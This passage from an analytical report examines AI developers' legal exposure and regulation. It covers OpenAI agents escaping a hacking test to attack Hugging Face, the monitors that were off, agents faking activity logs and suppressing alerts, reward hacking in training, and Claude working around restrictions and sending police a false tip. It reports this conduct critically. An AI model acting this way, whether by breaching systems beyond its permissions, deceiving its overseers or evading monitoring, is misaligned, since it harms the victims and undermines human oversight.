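OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or appreciate its significance. But an internal team had seen it in May, and the responders to the June alert had traced suspicious activity to it. If the leaders were unaware, both groups must have failed to tell them or failed to understand what they had seen. The tobacco case involved the same problem of scattered knowledge. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI's managers kept the groups apart on purpose, so this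 looks more like a failure to act on a known risk than an effort to suppress it.

The lack of monitoring on these hacking tests is a more likely example of a company not looking for risks. OpenAI had built a system that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags bad behaviour. It ran the system on many of its largest training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. In July it said it had deliberately left its normal safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible reason to turn off a filter that stops a model from attacking, but it doesn't explain the lack of a monitor, which can watch a model without interfering.

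Calling this strategic ignorance would require evidence that someone left the monitors off to avoid finding a problem. No such evidence has appeared, and an oversight or a wish to save computing power could explain why they were off just as well. Still, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so these were among the tests where an escape would be most dangerous.

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system it had in July was probably worse at catching this kind of behaviour, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors. An easier precaution might also have helped. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT, and the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym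 fell by more than a factor of 100. However, testing a better-behaved model might also reveal less about how well it can hack.

OpenAI also admitted that its training may have made the problem worse. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. Nobody intended this, and the company found it only when it reviewed old training runs. The case counts as an honest error unless evidence shows that staff knew about such rewards and left them in place.

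After the attack, OpenAI took several expensive steps. It paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and required monitoring for tests of its more capable models. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Forlini noted that the technical report omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents, and the company did not respond to her question about the omission. Those instructions could matter a great deal in court, because they might show whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay inside the test.

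### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition.

Governments have long used public nuisance law against people who blocked roads or fouled rivers. In California it covers harm to health, property or public comfort that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court applied it to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, but only because they knew at the time that it was dangerous. Other courts have been more cautious. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the sale of a lawful product.

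The Oklahoma ruling may help OpenAI less than it would help a drug company, because California's complaint is about how OpenAI runs its tests, not about a product it sold. Nuisance law was originally meant for cases close to this one, in which a dangerous activity affected the neighbours. The harder question may be whether enough people were affected. The state argues that a future incident could put anyone who relies on a computer or the internet at risk, but the known victims so far are particular organisations.

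California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, whether or not they harm a competitor. A statement can break the law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it, whereas in the tobacco case the government had to prove that the companies intended to defraud. California could win this claim without showing that anyone at OpenAI lied, so a victory would not by itself prove suppression.

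California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the conduct, a remedy that the federal government failed to get from the tobacco companies. It also wants $2,500 for each violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. Counting 80 incidents would lead to a penalty of $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while counting a million misled users would lead to one of $2.5 billion.

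The next table lists allegations from the opening of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* by the California Attorney General's Office.

| California's allegation | OpenAI's admission or reply | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was "entirely foreseeable" | Early signs should have led to a faster response | Whether anyone with the power to stop the tests understood the danger |
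| OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | It left some safeguards off deliberately, and its monitors weren't running | Whether this was reasonable at the time |
| OpenAI misled the public by promising secure tests and robust monitoring | It takes the problem seriously and has published detailed reports | What staff knew when the company made each promise |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI acknowledged this to the attorney general's office | How serious the incidents were, and how many tests OpenAI ran |
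| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general | What the state asked for and what OpenAI withheld |

The state's lawyers write that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Much of the argument about foreseeability depends on which it did. If staff ignored the signs, they knew about the risk and carried on, whereas a company that missed them may have been careless or badly organised without knowingly accepting the risk. Emails and chat messages from late May to early July would help show which happened, and discovery could produce them unless the two sides settle first, as Meta and the states did.

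The 80 incidents are also hard to interpret. The figure comes from the state's description of what OpenAI said in private, so it is weaker evidence than a published admission. It could include serious break-ins alongside cases where an agent briefly opened a web page it wasn't supposed to see. The state lists some worrying examples, including access to an Australian government database and an attack on OpenAI's own systems. In late July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, and described only a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's login details. That could be consistent with 80 incidents, since OpenAI was still searching its records. But its statement would look much worse if it already knew about most of them then.

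California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI has mostly sent back public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Companies often take months to hand over documents, so a thin response within seven weeks is weak evidence of obstruction. The state also makes a more serious claim, that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If a court confirms this, the refusal would count as hiding information in the ordinary sense. OpenAI did show some openness by giving METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of what its agents had done, but it chose what their investigation would cover.

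OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

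But if every lab had noticed the problem before July, the attack would have been easier to foresee. Learned Hand, the judge behind the cost-benefit test for negligence, ruled in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios that a whole industry can be careless. The reply also doesn't address the claim that the company misled people. If OpenAI promised that its tests were secure when staff knew they weren't, problems at other labs wouldn't excuse that.

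Much of the state's case comes from material OpenAI chose to publish. Bonta cites the company's October report that its agents could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, and a later OpenAI study that found more capable models are harder to supervise. As with Meta's research, using such results in court could discourage other companies from publishing theirs.

The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The warning suggests that the state didn't have to rely on outsiders for its view of the danger, but it is a forecast about future systems, not evidence of what managers knew about ExploitGym in July.

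### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. They argue that building AI that improves itself and trying to build superintelligence, among other practices, break the Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). None of the companies had responded in court by the day after the nonprofits sued.

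To prove that the companies know about the danger, the plaintiffs quote their own executives and publications. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* includes these examples:

- In 2015, Sam Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world".
- In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%.
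- Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".
- Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".
- Mark Zuckerberg said that people must keep control of superintelligence so that it "serves rather than endangers us".

It took decades of lawsuits to establish what tobacco executives privately believed about the dangers of their products. Executives at frontier AI developers have discussed the danger of their technology in public, so plaintiffs hardly need discovery to show that the companies take it seriously. These statements also make it hard to accuse the companies of hiding the general risk. If the companies have acted wrongly on that risk, it is by continuing despite a danger they openly discuss, which is closer to ignoring a risk than suppressing it.

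The quotations are also weak evidence about any particular model. Altman made his remark in the year OpenAI was founded, before it had any models. Amodei's 25% is a guess about the future of AI as a whole. DuPont's knowledge was much more specific, because its tap-water tests showed that a particular chemical had reached particular homes.

The plaintiffs have a stronger example in Anthropic's amended registration statement for selling shares, filed the same week. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned investors that an AI catastrophe could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. A company can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, so it has good reason to be careful, but it also has reason to list every conceivable risk, because investors can't easily complain later about a risk it disclosed. Even so, the warning comes close to an admission that the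 company could face the judgment-proof problem.

The plaintiffs also cite actual incidents, including one reported by Anthropic itself, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. They write that several developers have investigated first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of loss-of-control events. We can't compare those numbers with OpenAI's 80 because there is no agreed definition of a loss-of-control event.

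The biggest obstacles for this lawsuit are legal. Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves. A judge could therefore dismiss the case without deciding whether the companies' AI is dangerous. The plaintiffs must also show that developing advanced AI is unlawful or unfair, and a well-known danger can still be legal, as leaded petrol was for decades.

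A freeze on all five companies being sued would remove the excuse, among the leading American developers, that someone else would do it. The Montreal Protocol did much the same for makers of CFCs. But a freeze would not bind DeepSeek or other developers in China.

### What would remain if the allegations failed

Some facts about these companies would stand even if California and the nonprofits lost and every other allegation failed. OpenAI has admitted that it had a contract clause that could punish former employees for speaking, and the documents confirm it. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, its staff saw signs of trouble more than a month earlier, and its monitors were not running on the tests. The executives' public warnings are also on record.

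We would lose the claims that OpenAI deceived the public about its testing, obstructed the state and held back economic research. Those claims come closest to what Takata and the tobacco companies did. The remaining claims are mostly about failures to look for problems and to act on warnings. These failures are serious, but they are of a different kind and need different remedies, such as compulsory monitoring and clear authority to stop a test.

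OpenAI also published much of the evidence against it, which suggests it was not trying to suppress the incident. However, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so OpenAI might have expected to be identified anyway. OpenAI's other incidents are a better test, especially any that the victims had not noticed. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. It would be hard to accuse OpenAI of hiding these intrusions if it warned the victims soon after discovering each one, but the accusation would be much more plausible if it waited until Bonta's subpoena arrived.

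## Company disclosures and outside ratings: frontier AI developers

Several leading AI developers sell their product while warning that it might kill everyone, whereas cigarette makers denied for decades that theirs killed people. AlgorithmWatch points out that the nuclear power industry, which also faces the possibility of catastrophe, has always played that possibility down. The leaders of the French AI developer Mistral, however, tend to dismiss such warnings about AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

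A company that warns about the risks of AI may be sincere, or it may be trying to advertise a powerful product or win favourable rules. AlgorithmWatch thinks the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different behaviour from the companies.

### Why a company might advertise its own danger

If the warnings are sincere, we would expect employees to repeat them even when that is awkward for their employer. In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, its researcher Samuel Marks said in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology "could cause human extinction". He said commercial pressure was one reason they kept going, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic replied that it supported a lawful, industry-wide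 way to pace the release of powerful models.

According to the marketing explanation, AI developers publicize the dangers of their models because calling a model dangerous also advertises its power. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. If this was hype, outside experts should have found the danger exaggerated. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The warning was therefore at least partly accurate, though it may also have served as advertising.

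Big companies can also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A company seeking that advantage would probably want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against both provisions in a November essay, quoted at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Amodei wants companies to be liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, rather than strictly liable. He also calls for compulsory testing and outside evaluators working inside companies, which would probably burden a small developer more than Anthropic.

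AlgorithmWatch bases its argument that the industry uses talk of existential risk as a distraction mainly on timing. A US government report from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's language about existential risk, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. But chatbots had improved enormously since 2021, so officials had other reasons to worry about new dangers. Better evidence would be an internal planning memo like the one Hill & Knowlton wrote for the tobacco companies, but no memo has surfaced that recommends talking about extinction to head off rules on discrimination or deepfakes.

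A weaker version of the argument has more support. Companies seem more willing to discuss hypothetical harms than harms people are suing them over. When Meta and YouTube went to trial in March 2026 over addictive design, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products, much as tobacco companies had. Yet Mark Zuckerberg talks openly about the danger of superintelligence. Nobody can claim damages for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so warning about one exposes a company to less liability than admitting to an injury.

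### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The document is more useful than an interview or a blog post because the company is legally liable for its contents. However, the cover carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not approved the shares or checked the document's accuracy.

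The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing fills 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Its length is a poor measure of candour, because many of those pages cover ordinary problems such as keeping staff and paying for data centres.

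Disclosures of problems that have already occurred are better evidence than lists of possible ones. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well the models follow its intentions "may decline" as a result. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

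The warnings about the future are more dramatic. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The filing also included the warning about insurers' capacity that the nonprofits later cited. Insurers are already wary of much smaller losses. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. This is useful evidence because insurers have money at stake and gain nothing from making AI sound powerful.

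Anthropic also admitted that competition could make its products less safe. Its success depends on building the best models, and their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reads Anthropic as expecting to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Using AI this way could also make safety testing harder, because Anthropic's models already do a growing share of its safety research and a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work.

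Mowshowitz still thinks the prospectus plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly, treating control of AI mostly as a routine problem, and understating Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Mills, by contrast, calls the document unusually candid. They are judging it by different standards. The warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild for Anthropic, whose chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%. An investor could not infer such odds from a statement that AI "could" pose this risk.

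Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company considered harm to the public only where it might cost shareholders money. Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned their loss of skills. Because a prospectus exists to inform investors, this objection supports Chakravorti's proposal to require a second document more than it supports calling the prospectus deceptive.

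Anthropic listed as a risk that its candid public statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation". Seventeen days later, the four nonprofits used such statements against the company in their lawsuit.

### Weaker promises to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. In it, the company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

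Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, but acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

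*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about future models. For example, protection against theft by state-backed hackers became a recommendation for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of non-binding safety goals.

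The old promise was also less firm than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 it could also do so if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that the promise was binding, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". One reader recalled in a reply that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word.

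The timing gives some support to the critics, because Anthropic relaxed its rule just as the rule was about to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to show in writing that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, roughly a doubling of the speed of AI progress. Anthropic did publish a report on the February model's sabotage risk, so it was not avoiding the subject.

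Williams and Freund report a better argument for the change. If a company must pause when it finds that a model is dangerous, it has a reason not to find out. Laws that punish knowledge create the same problem, as the section on economic theory described. Anthropic removed the penalty, whereas drug regulators keep it and make companies prove safety, so an unclear result counts against the company. Anthropic still chooses most of its own tests and judges the results, and its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

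Anthropic retained a promise to delay a very capable model if the company has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the model is safe. The promise no longer applies if Anthropic loses that lead. The leading team in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race behaves similarly.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, and that some companies had made their promises depend on competitors. They weren't necessarily copying Anthropic, since some may have changed their policies first. Google DeepMind also extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks. The institute found no procedure at xAI linking failed safety tests to release decisions.

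### The false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

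In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

How bad the delay looks depends on when Anthropic's staff noticed the tip. They withheld it if they found it in July, but if they found it in September and told the police promptly, the company was failing to monitor its models. A dated record of the discovery would show which happened.

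Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, because the police might never have traced a message in their spam folder to an AI company. OpenAI, by contrast, admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face's servers after Hugging Face had announced it. But Anthropic was also about to file its prospectus, and investors could have sued if it had left out known incidents.

### The six-week delay

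In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely it follows its developer's intentions. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

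Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a much longer pause, expect the delay to make little difference to safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length, partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

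Both could be right. A late product can cost a company sales even if it hardly changes when the technology becomes dangerous.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. This got less attention but might matter more. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

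A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause might fall in a natural gap between training runs. Training schedules from before the decision would show whether it did. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to check those schedules, if their access is as broad as the company says.

The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. Investors evidently did not think the delay would seriously hurt the company, or they valued the reassurance more. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest a short delay is ruinous.

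The delay matters for the argument Anthropic made in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down without regulators' help. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down a little by itself. Either a company can be more cautious than these executives implied, or the delay was too small to test their claim. Lifland's estimate points to the second explanation.

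OpenAI also paused some training and held back its largest planned run, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced comparable delays. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind said they would support a pause if their competitors, including those in China, also paused under terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they did not say what would trigger or end a pause.

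### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents. They also surveyed nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

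| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
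| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Large gaps between scores are more trustworthy than small ones. OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, so its fall from C+ to C is weak evidence of a decline. The experts each chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

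The index also reflects the institute's priorities. It gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Someone who worries more about discrimination or lost jobs might rank the companies differently.

A more basic problem is that the index rewards disclosure. The institute says it can't verify what companies report, and often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe its practices. Anthropic's best grade is for information sharing. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

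The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the summer's incidents. OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad range of tests. The next month, its agents escaped during one of those tests. The experts had graded OpenAI much lower in existential safety, which includes internal monitoring, so the index did contain a warning. But they could not have learned from public documents that the monitors were off during hacking tests. Outside reviewers with access to OpenAI's systems later found other gaps in its internal monitoring, and the company then extended that monitoring.

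## Rules and corporate structures that now bind AI developers

The reviewers who found those gaps could look inside OpenAI's systems only because OpenAI let them. No American law yet requires developers to give outside auditors access, although one in Illinois will from 2028. The American laws already in force rely mainly on what companies report about themselves.

### California's law and the tobacco precedent

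In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of leading AI developers and a way to shut their models down. He then asked a group of academics for advice. In their report, Bommasani and colleagues did not argue for any particular bill, but they used the tobacco industry as a cautionary example. The first compulsory warning on American cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line. Tobacco companies had lobbied for it and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts.

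The academics concluded that companies should have to disclose what they know about risks and that someone independent should check those disclosures, since tobacco companies had distorted the evidence even when it was public. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, focuses much more on disclosure than on independent checks. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had expanded it using the academics' recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

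California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

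According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. It sets no safety standard of its own, so a company can comply by publishing a weak framework and keeping to it. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, but it does now bind a company to a promise for as long as the promise stays in its framework.

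The first public test of this came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI disputes this, and the state does not appear to have brought a case. Such disputes depend on how precisely a company worded its promises, which gives its lawyers a reason to make the next framework vaguer.

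### The attack that California did not count

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to the state office that receives reports under the law. An official there told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement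 to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe would be the hardest for the attack to meet.

They also doubted whether the agents had deceived anyone, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later in August, after the state official had given the office's view, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A reporting law is meant to reveal facts like this, but California's law requires someone to establish them before the duty to report begins.

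A reporting rule triggered mostly by injuries can leave a risk hidden for years when the harm is slow to appear. Under a similar rule for chemicals, DuPont would not have had to report the PFOA it found in its neighbours' tap water in 1984, because nobody had visibly fallen ill.

Arnold and Llerena want companies to report a much wider range of events, including security failures and unexpected abilities, but with less urgency for most of them. They also warn that if the duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessments, with no minimum requirements for those assessments, a company could avoid reporting by assessing less, and the law would then encourage strategic ignorance.

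It is hard to tell how well developers follow SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming the companies, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later laws, but recommends that the state get more information about serious incidents and build up independent testing. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. This suggests that regulators and developers are hiring from the same small group of experts. The moves don't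 discredit the report's recommendations, which would require more of the companies.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies much of SB 53, including the definition of an incident, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report one. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell the police or another safety agency within 24 hours. The Act also creates an office that can write further rules, so New York could ask for more detail without passing a new law, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

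Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 but, unlike California, required independent audits. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). This fixes a serious weakness, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. A compliance audit also can't show that a developer's framework is any good.

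The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find, whereas the American state laws mostly require a developer to describe what it does. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and apply to models above a computing threshold one-tenth as high as California's. Developers must also report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the EU share confidential information with other countries under special agreements, so American officials might learn about an American company's accident from the EU.

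| Law | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Start | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No known fine |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Not yet in force |
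| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 | No known fine |

The EU row is based on the Act as adopted in 2024. The Commission has been able to impose fines under it for only four months, so the lack of fines so far is weak evidence of how strictly it will enforce the law.

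### What the maximum fine is worth

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $7.6 million an hour. At that rate, eight minutes of revenue would cover California's maximum fine for one violation, and 24 minutes would cover New York's $3 million. If sales continued at that rate for a year, a 3% European fine would be about $2 billion.

Suppose a developer of that size released a model before finishing the tests it had promised, and the early release raised one week's revenue by 1%. The developer would take in about $13 million more and face a fine of at most $1 million for breaking the promise. A prosecutor might allege many violations, but the fine for one broken promise is a weak deterrent even if the company is certain to be caught.

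New York originally planned fines of $10 million and $30 million but amended the law to bring it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $30 million would be only four hours of Anthropic's revenue. A fixed limit on fines also hits smaller companies harder. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, over 100 times the percentage for Anthropic. A fine based on a percentage of revenue, like the EU's, avoids this disparity.

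Publicity may deter developers more than the American fines do. Johnson found that press releases about workplace safety fines worked where unions were strong enough to penalize employers for a bad reputation. AI researchers are scarce and can easily change employers, so they may have similar power without a union.

### Protection for whistleblowers

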